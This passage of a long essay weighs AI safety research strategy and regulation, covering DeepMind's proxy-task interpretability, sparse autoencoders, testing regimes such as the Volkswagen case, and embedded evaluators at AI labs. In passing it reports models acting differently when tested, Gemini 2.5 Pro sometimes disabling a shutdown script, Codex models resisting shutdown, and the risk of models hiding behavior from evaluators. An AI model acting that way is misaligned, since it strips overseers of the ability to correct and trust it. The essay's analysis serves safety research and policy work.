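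Keeping a model unreleased isn't a complete halt either. One of Dai's commenters warned that a catastrophe could begin during testing or training, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in forced the company to pause its own training. The problem became visible by causing harm, which is a bad way to discover the most dangerous problems.

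Governments can make companies wait even when the companies' leaders would rather not. On June 12, Anthropic took offline two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. The company said the order didn't specify the national security concerns behind it (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began returning the next day. The government held back the two models for 18 days, but it is hard to say whether an open safety problem was among its unstated reasons.

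This suggests that leaders sometimes wait, for days or weeks. The loss of 24 percentage points in the example with a 10% yearly chance depends on leaders waiting an extra five years, and nobody has shown any sign of waiting that long. Amodei considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. If a visible problem can make leaders wait a few weeks at most, solving it early lowers the chance of solving the hidden one in the example by less than a percentage point. The benefit of working on visible problems easily outweighs that loss if they are at all dangerous.

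This could change under a law that Amodei wants, which would let the government block the release, internal use or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports the idea but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable. If such a law worked, companies would have to wait while regulators could see an unsolved problem, and Dai's premise would be much closer to the truth than it is now. Solving a visible problem could then bring deployment forward by years, unless regulators also had grounds to hold a model back for dangers that nobody had yet shown them how to test for.

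## The argument that tractable pieces add up

Wentworth and Dai both doubt that work on tractable problems does much about the dangers that matter most. Many people who do this work would agree that no single result will make AI safe. But they expect the results to add up, and they think researchers who lack regular feedback tend to go wrong without noticing.

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, is an early statement of this view. They criticize researchers who lose interest in a safeguard because they think it would fail against a hypothetical superintelligent system. They would rather ask whether a measure improves the current situation. Small improvements can matter over time. If the chance of getting through a single year safely rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the chance of disaster over a century falls from 9.5% to 1%.

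Computer security already works like this. Nobody has proved that RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, is unbreakable, and defenders mostly try to make attacks harder. They also combine safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and a clever attacker will look for those. Hendrycks and Woodside reply that defenders can use AI too, so the outcome depends on the gap between attack and defense. They concede that nobody should expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others. Their case for partial safeguards therefore depends on people never letting one system get that far ahead.

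They also argue for starting early, because safety researchers have to notice a problem, find a way to measure it, try a solution and discover its flaws. Even in mathematics, that last step can take years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before anyone found the error. An informal argument about a machine that nobody has built is presumably easier to get wrong than a proof, and harder to check.

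Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to show that a safety score has improved by more than general progress would have brought anyway. Image classifiers that are more accurate in general also tend to be better at spotting unusual inputs, so a company could improve its score on that safety test just by building a better classifier.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) contrast interpretability with most of machine learning, where a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark and researchers have moved to harder benchmarks over time. Interpretability has no agreed standard of success, and they think this is one reason why a large field has had so little practical effect. They want researchers to judge the work by the decisions it enables, though they still see a place for purely exploratory research.

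### Proxy tasks and North Stars

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came to a similar conclusion about its own research. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but in December 2025 it announced that it was now working on whichever safety problems it could get feedback on. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the new approach and urges other researchers to adopt it.

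The team calls its real goal on a project a *North Star*. It is an intermediate step toward a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. One North Star is to stop models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Researchers can't study this goal directly because the models for which it matters most don't exist yet. They instead choose a *proxy task*, an objective task on a current model that should show whether a method is bringing them closer to the North Star. Here the proxy task is to suppress the difference in a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic partly did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

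To judge a proxy task, researchers should imagine succeeding at it and ask whether they would then believe they had made progress toward the North Star. If they wouldn't, they need another task. Even a task that passes this test can stop being a good proxy, because Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. The team imagines a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now". It would get an excellent score on a test full of such models but miss strategic deception.

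Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to challenge their proxy tasks regularly by asking how someone could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, what the task leaves out and what happens on different data. If the task stops tracking the North Star, they should change the task. They should also try the simplest methods first, so that they don't credit an elaborate technique with something a better prompt could do. Researchers who start from curiosity instead of a task get about two weeks before they have to look for a proxy task that validates what they have found. They can extend the deadline, but preferably only once.

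The team's work on shutdown shows how well the method can work. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so a simple test had corrected an alarming first impression. Palisade, a research group, later tested some of OpenAI's Codex models and found that they occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

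The method also means deliberately postponing work on some dangers. When the best available proxy tasks are very poor, the team usually recommends waiting for more capable models to provide better ones. One example is detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, a problem the team considers extremely important. This advice is sensible for a researcher who could learn almost nothing about the problem today. But if everyone followed it, the field would work on dangers in the order they became measurable, and the worst might not come early.

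### Sparse autoencoders

The team changed its method largely because of its experience with *sparse autoencoders*. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns a list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list, *h*, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from *h*. Researchers hope that each entry in *h*, called a *latent*, will respond to a single recognizable concept, such as legal terminology. In the basic version, training minimizes

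‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The expression ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original, while ‖*h*‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries in *h*, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how heavily sparsity counts against accuracy.

Nobody knows what a language model's true concepts are, so researchers couldn't check whether an autoencoder had found them. Instead, they mostly tried to make reconstruction more accurate at the same sparsity. They succeeded, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error allowed them to do, and perfect reconstruction, which would have been impressive, seemed unrealistic. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly, using only one latent at a time, by giving every possible input its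 own latent. This would explain nothing about the model. Neel Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his DeepMind team's change of method, said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later measured how loose the connection was in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and counted how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, four leading designs all explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but one recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is worrying for safety because the concept someone needs to find may be one that a model rarely uses. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values scored almost as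 well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure of how interpretable the latents were.

By then, DeepMind's team had tried the technique on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user intends harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on prompts containing some jailbreaks and tested them on prompts containing others. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected a detector based on a few latents to cope well with them too, because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. But a detector based on one latent couldn't fit the training examples. One based on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Linear probes also did worse when trained on reconstructed activations,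 which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested detectors of this kind in four difficult conditions, including scarce data and mislabeled examples, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers really wanted autoencoders to do better and were "initially tricked" by promising results. The advantage kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against.

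After these and other disappointing results, DeepMind's team cut back its work on autoencoders but didn't conclude that they were useless. Smith and colleagues had used one to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which a detector could have exploited without learning anything about harm. Nanda thinks autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody was looking for, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

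Critics of checkable properties can reasonably cite this case. Able researchers spent months improving a score because they could compute it, and the score had little to do with what they wanted. But defenders can cite it too, because the team discovered the problem by running other checkable tests. The team chose a number without asking what success would show, and its own test of a proxy would have exposed that mistake.

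The case also raises a problem for the corrected method. To train a linear probe, researchers need labeled examples of what they want to detect. They had thousands of prompts with and without harmful intent, but they can't collect examples of a danger that nobody has thought of. Autoencoders may help them find such dangers by revealing things they weren't looking for, but the value of that is much harder to measure. To partly address this, DeepMind's team supports tasks such as blind audits, in which researchers search a model for a goal that other researchers have hidden there.

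### Noticing that a proxy has failed

Critics of the new method have focused on the advice to keep checking one's own proxies. According to a June 2026 review, the framework's central unsolved problem is when and how researchers should do this, and who should do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also lists "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

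Later work on autoencoders suggests that the worry is justified. Karvonen and colleagues created SAEBench, a suite of eight measures, because better reconstruction didn't reliably bring better practical performance. About a year later, David Chanin, who had helped create the suite, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommended abandoning two of them. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder was trained. When Chanin compared similar designs, many of the tests ranked a different one first if he repeated the training with different random numbers.

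His audit also shows how researchers can catch a bad proxy. A good proxy should match the truth on artificial data where the truth is known, and it should rise during training. It should give the same autoencoder nearly the same score twice, and its differences between autoencoders should be larger than its random variation. It should also rank them consistently when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter. These checks are much more specific than "attack your own proxies", though a proxy could pass most of them and still measure the wrong thing. Only the comparison with known truth tests for that directly, and nobody can make that comparison when the danger is loss of control.

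Small changes add up to progress only if researchers can tell which ones are improvements. Suppose they make 50 successive choices between a change that makes a method 2% better and one that makes it 2% worse, each time choosing the one that scores higher on a proxy. If that is the better change 80% of the time, the method ends up about 82% better on average. At 50%, it ends up no better on average, and at 40%, it ends up 18% worse. In every case the researchers see 50 choices that favored the higher score, and could easily think they are making progress.

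The most reliable test Chanin found is adapted from the one Kantamneni and Engels used, with 113 datasets instead of the 5 in an earlier version. So a study that failed to show that autoencoders were useful gave other researchers a better way to evaluate them, which is the kind of accumulation defenders have in mind.

A different criticism is that proxy tasks can crowd out understanding even if they work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), yogesh distinguishes learning how a model works from improving some practical measure of its behavior. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work, but under the new method they compete with people who ignore the internals and just adjust the prompt. Over time, the projects that survive will be those that improved the measure, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This resembles Wentworth's story about Alice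 and Bob, with the proxy task in place of the funder.

DeepMind's team has a partial answer, which is that proxy tasks can test understanding. If researchers think they know why a model behaves deceptively, they can predict the smallest prompt change that would stop the deception, then test that prediction. The team also accepts that some people should do undirected basic science, but thinks interpretability already has too much of it because many researchers find it more appealing. Wentworth thinks researchers avoid hard theoretical problems because they are unpleasant to work on. Both complaints could be true, since researchers can be drawn to elegant puzzles as well as easy benchmarks.

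### Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a broader disagreement in the comments under Google DeepMind's post. He doubted that people make important discoveries by planning their impact in advance. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. He also complained that large parts of the field, including evaluations and demonstrations of frightening behavior, no longer aim at anything that could solve misalignment. Most of the field, he said, was optimizing for "a really persuasive memo to send to politicians". He thought pragmatic interpretability was better than that but a step in the same direction.

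Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe they can reduce the risk substantially through incremental work. He argued that nearly all progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks it could succeed in AI should generally favor it. He listed several approaches that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning. He added that people might not know in advance that the problem was solved.

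When questioned, Ngo separated two complaints that he had run together. The first was that some people have stopped trying to make models more aligned and work mainly for political effect. The second was about people who do try, but as engineers. He would like more of them to work as scientists. He would recognize scientific work by its potential to reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and by whether people would know beforehand that it had worked. He said that relying on engineering means "getting lucky" and thought engineering could also do harm, but he didn't claim that it is useless.

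Shah's claim about history is probably true, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. He agreed that "engineering" in this discussion covers much of what most people call science, including much academic research, so almost any progress short of a scientific revolution supports his claim. Much of that progress also came in fields where people could survive their mistakes and learn from them, as carmakers do. Critics of incremental AI safety think people may lose that ability when they need it most.

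In his better argument, Shah pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, on which an improvement matters most in the middle. On a standard curve of this kind, an improvement that raises a 50% chance to 62% would raise a 1% chance only to 1.6%. Ngo puts the risk of catastrophe below 50%, and Shah finds it odd for someone with that view to expect so little from incremental work. Expecting so little would make sense if the world were already nearly safe or nearly doomed, or if people had almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements, but Shah considers such views unusual. However, DeepMind's autoencoder researchers spent several months unable to tell which changes were improvements, on a problem where nothing was trying to fool them. If models learn to deceive their evaluators, it will be less far-fetched to assume that people can't recognize improvements.

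### Bricks and trees

People worried about whether small results add up long before AI safety was a field. In "Chaos in the Brickyard", a 1963 letter to the journal *Science*, Bernard Forscher compared facts to bricks and explanations to buildings. In his story, builders at first have bricks made for the building they are planning. Then brickmaking becomes a separate trade, and the brickmakers make as many bricks as they can, until builders can't find the right ones in the heap or clear ground to build on. Eventually some people stop distinguishing a pile of bricks from a building.

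A North Star is a reasonable answer to Forscher, because a researcher who has one must say which building a brick is for. But somebody still has to put the bricks together, and choosing a proxy task doesn't make that anyone's job. Autoencoder research came close to Forscher's brickyard when researchers justified one design after another by a slightly better score. Relying on those scores made it harder to find the designs worth building on, because a lucky run could look the same as a real improvement.

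Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI research, raised a different problem. Researchers at the time often treated a program that could do a little as the first step toward one that could do everything a mind can. Dreyfus called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He compared it to climbing a tree and claiming progress toward the moon, since the climber gets closer with each branch but no amount of climbing will get him there.

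AI has since gone much further than Dreyfus expected, but mainly through neural networks that learn from data, whereas he had been criticizing programs built on hand-written rules. He was too pessimistic about what AI could achieve but largely right about the limits of that approach. Someone can likewise believe that AI safety is achievable and still want people to stop pursuing a current line of safety research because they think it won't get there.

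Early results don't settle whether a method is a first step or a dead end, because a method that eventually fails can show progress sooner than one that works. Identifying what would eventually stop the method, and checking whether that obstacle is shrinking, is more informative. DeepMind's team did this belatedly with autoencoders and concluded that the autoencoders' remaining error showed no sign of going away.

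Researchers can also apply a method to the next generation of models without adjusting it. If it keeps working, they have some reason to expect it to work on the generation after that, much more than if they had to rebuild it every time. Forscher's story suggests checking whether other people build on the result, as Chanin did with the detection tests. It also helps if researchers state beforehand what outcome would make them give up. Smith and colleagues came close to this when they reasoned that a valuable technique should already be able to do something useful, then chose a task on which they expected it to do well.

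A method could pass all these tests through five generations of models and fail on the sixth, because the sixth was the first that could hide its behavior from the people using the method. Shah can accept that possibility, since he doesn't require anyone to know in advance that the problem is solved. Ngo wants that knowledge, which would take something closer to a proof about the system itself, because a record of past successes can't provide it. This is part of the appeal of formal verification.

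## The argument that only checkable rules can bind

Researchers can disagree for years about whether a method is making AI safer, but a regulator has to decide by a deadline whether a company has broken a rule, and the company may then challenge the decision in court. People who write rules therefore have reasons to prefer checkable properties, and those reasons don't depend on how research makes progress.

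Suppose a law forbids companies to release an "unreasonably dangerous" model. A company can't tell beforehand whether its model complies, so a cautious company may hold back a harmless one while a reckless company releases whatever it likes. If a model then hurts somebody, the reckless company's experts will testify that the danger was reasonable given what anyone knew. Officials also have wide discretion in applying the law, and could go easy on companies they like. A rule that a model must refuse 99% of the requests on a published list avoids these problems, because the company can run the list itself, an outsider can run it again to prove a breach, and the official only has to read the result.

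Companies have some reason to worry about official discretion. Anthropic says the June export-control order against two of its models didn't specify the concerns behind it, and a company can hardly fix a problem that nobody has described. In September, a group of policy advocates objected to the confidential process by which the government reviews the most advanced models, and asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for those reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

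### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and argues that it appeals most to officials with little authority of their own. French state engineers in the nineteenth century were excellent mathematicians, but they had elite training and secure positions, and they used calculation to support their own judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers was more exposed, because railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies all had reasons to attack its decisions about where to build dams and levees. In 1936, Congress required the benefits of flood control projects to exceed their costs. Over the following decades, the Corps and its rivals turned cost-benefit analysis into uniform procedures.

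On this account, people value a number because it doesn't depend on who calculates it, and may do so even if it isn't very accurate. The Corps could often find enough benefits to justify a project it wanted. But its opponents could check a published calculation line by line, which they couldn't do with an engineer's opinion.

AI regulators are plausibly more like the Corps than like the French engineers. They know less about the most advanced models than the companies do, the companies suspect them of favoritism, and much of the public trusts neither side. Porter's history explains why such officials would want a score, but it doesn't show that the score would measure the right thing.

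The claim that *only* checkable rules can bind is also too strong. Courts convict people of careless driving without a numerical test for carelessness, and manufacturers pay damages for failing to take reasonable care. Drivers and manufacturers can learn roughly what those words mean from decades of earlier cases, but AI developers have few such cases to learn from. Courts also mostly apply these standards after somebody has been hurt, which is little help with loss of control because it might leave nobody able to sue.

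### Three ways to write a rule

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), law professor Cary Coglianese and David Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. To cut a factory's pollution, a regulator can require a particular filter, limit what comes out of the chimney, or make the factory study its own processes and write a plan for polluting less.

| What the rule requires | Example for an AI company | Where it suits | How it tends to fail |
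|---|---|---|---|
| Particular means | Remove weapons research from the training data | Similar firms and a known remedy | The remedy stops working, or a better one appears |
| A test result | Refuse 99% of the requests on a list | Harms that are cheap to measure | Firms pass the test without reducing the harm |
| A management process | Identify a model's risks and plan for each | Varied firms and harms that are hard to measure | Firms write documents and change little else |

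Rules that require particular safety methods would go out of date quickly in AI. In 2022, a regulator might sensibly have required companies to train their models on human feedback, then the leading way to improve model behavior. But such training can make wrong answers more convincing, so a company that obeyed the rule could have made its model more misleading and still had a good legal defense.

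Coglianese prefers management processes for AI. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), he and Colton Crum argue that AI systems and their uses vary too much for regulators to prescribe one fixed approach. Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to plan for themselves works. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared more than 30,000 American manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases fell further in states that made plants plan their own reductions, though the effect seems to have faded after about six years. Bennear could measure the effect only because plants had to report how many pounds of chemicals they released. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a company's planning has reduced the risk of losing control of its models.

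Levy and Perl (2026) make a particularly clear case for test results in *Bounding the Black Box*. They complain that the EU's AI Act and the main American guidance expect companies to keep risk acceptable without specifying an acceptable level. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the limit applies. A statistical test would calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was below δ. Choosing δ is a value judgment, so the authority would have to make it openly, and the engineers would only measure. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test against the same δ.

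Checking that a failure rate is very small takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below δ, we need *n* independent trials without a failure, where (1 − δ)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For small δ, this takes about 3/δ trials, so a limit of one in a thousand requires about 3,000. Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Testing for that rate would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

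Levy and Perl's method needs far fewer trials because it assumes that certain scores inside the calculation follow a bell curve, and it estimates the rare failures from the curve's shape. They concede that the assumption doesn't always hold, and give the example of language models given text with random typing errors. They also exclude deliberate attacks. No number of trials would catch a model that behaves well only during trials.

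Aviation regulators don't rely on such a test for software either. Under DO-178, the standard that Levy and Perl admire, they look at how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked the code, which in Coglianese's terms is closer to a management process than to a test result.

### Volkswagen's published test

Car exhaust is much easier to measure than anything important about an AI model, but requiring a test result still failed to control it. American rules limited Volkswagen's diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, measured in a laboratory on a published driving cycle. The company's software recognized the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

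In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests. The agency's notice covered about 482,000 American cars, and Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

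Critics of test-based rules can fairly cite this case, but the numerical emissions limit also helped to convict Volkswagen. Without it, the researchers would have shown only that some cars were dirtier than others. The government also had a broader rule banning "defeat devices" that weaken emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year and confessed only after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next model year without an explanation. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. So the regulators needed the test, a rule against defeating its purpose, and the power to keep cars off the market.

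European regulators had a harder time. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the American study, found that 15 recent diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Some manufacturers later argued that their cars reduced emission controls in cold weather to protect the engine, which European law sometimes allowed. In 2017, the EU added a road test for new models, but at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

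Volkswagen could write its software because it knew exactly what the test involved. Yet companies need to know a good deal about a test if they are to know whether they comply. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a partial solution for AI. They write a test question's power to tell leading models apart as

φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have prepared for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches capability. A fixed test therefore loses value as models improve, even if nobody cheats, and publishing the questions makes it lose value sooner. Esposito and Zhang would keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but publish the procedures and put the test under independent governance.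 Companies would be in the position of students who know the syllabus but not the exam. They would also have to trust whoever sets the exam, and distrust of officials was much of the reason for wanting a test.

### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, has had problems even without clever cheating. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who use certain automated tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

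The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and still comply, although it might be violating federal discrimination law. Auditors also don't have to check whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled people, or whether it picks good employees.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool meets this test, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

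In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about the tools in about two years, which isn't surprising, since rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part in the decision.

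Anyone with the data can reproduce the ratios, so this property is fully checkable. But it constrains hardly any employers. The rule about who must be tested is vague, so employers largely decide whether they are covered. The city also rarely checks compliance, and even a terrible ratio has no consequence under the law.

### The EU code's duty to look for other risks

The EU's code of practice requires much more than scores from the AI companies that sign it. They must always assess four specified risks and look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must describe how each risk might lead to harm, decide whether it is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. They set their own thresholds for what is acceptable, which must be measurable where possible. The code is therefore mostly a management rule,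 though it includes a test that each company designs.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these obligations. OpenAI looks for risks through a "holistic" process that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments. It currently identifies four categories, the same four that the code names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI may have looked hard and found nothing else that belonged on the list, but a company that stopped looking after the compulsory four would publish the same list, and a regulator would struggle to prove which had happened.

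OpenAI also relies on judgment when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. This gives it a lot of discretion. But judgment can also make a company more careful than a test would. OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A rule that counted only positive test results would have treated those models as below the threshold.

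OpenAI writes down why it accepts a risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A regulator can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. If one has and OpenAI has carried on as before, the regulator can point to the company's own document.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't properly assess this kind of reasoning from published documents alone. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment and workspace, and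 Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it didn't adequately support this claim. METR based this conclusion on its reading of the argument rather than on a failed test, and a rule without a score needs someone to make that kind of judgment.

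The reviewers thought better of Anthropic's August report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Other people can't easily check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

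*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public can miss. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.2.

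In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

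The published disagreements count against Gyges's view that METR is no check at all. Still, METR might find that Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds but be unable to show anyone else the evidence, and it can't force Anthropic to respond.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of oversight the accord calls for. Companies should have controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

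Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the constitution "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

In December, the companies agreed to two deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each will have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

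The dates make part of the accord checkable. On January 1, a journalist could find out whether a company had hired an auditor. It will be much harder to find out whether the audit is any good, and Stan notes that the accord sets no date for finishing one. If the minimum standards that auditors check against are internal, a company could write lenient ones and get an honest report that it met them. At least until Congress turns the accord into law, a company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment.

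### The Nimrod safety case

Internal assessments, an independent adviser and an official sign-off didn't prevent the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft. On September 2, 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BAE Systems had prepared it, the technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

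Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, and the people involved assumed the aircraft were safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to get through. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified while giving its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading the reports.

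A defender of checkable rules could say that this happens when there is no test to fail. That is partly right, because a failing score on the first page would have been harder to overlook than an unfinished list of hazards. But anyone who opened the reports could have counted the open hazards. The people responsible had a good check available and didn't use it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety.

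METR read Anthropic's argument and said publicly that it fell short, but evaluators may not read as closely after years of routine reports on models that haven't caused a catastrophe. A law could help by requiring companies to answer every open objection in writing before they release a model, and evaluators to list the important evidence they were not allowed to see. An inspector could check both from the documents and fine a company that skipped a step. But the inspector couldn't tell whether the evaluators had thought of the right dangers, and a company that had to satisfy the inspector might assign its best people to the paperwork.

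## Does rewarding what is measured take effort from the rest?

In Wentworth's selection model, rewards change which researchers stay in a field, but rewards can also change how the same people spend their time. Economists have a standard model of this second effect, and researchers have looked for it among family doctors and carmakers.

### A worker with two tasks

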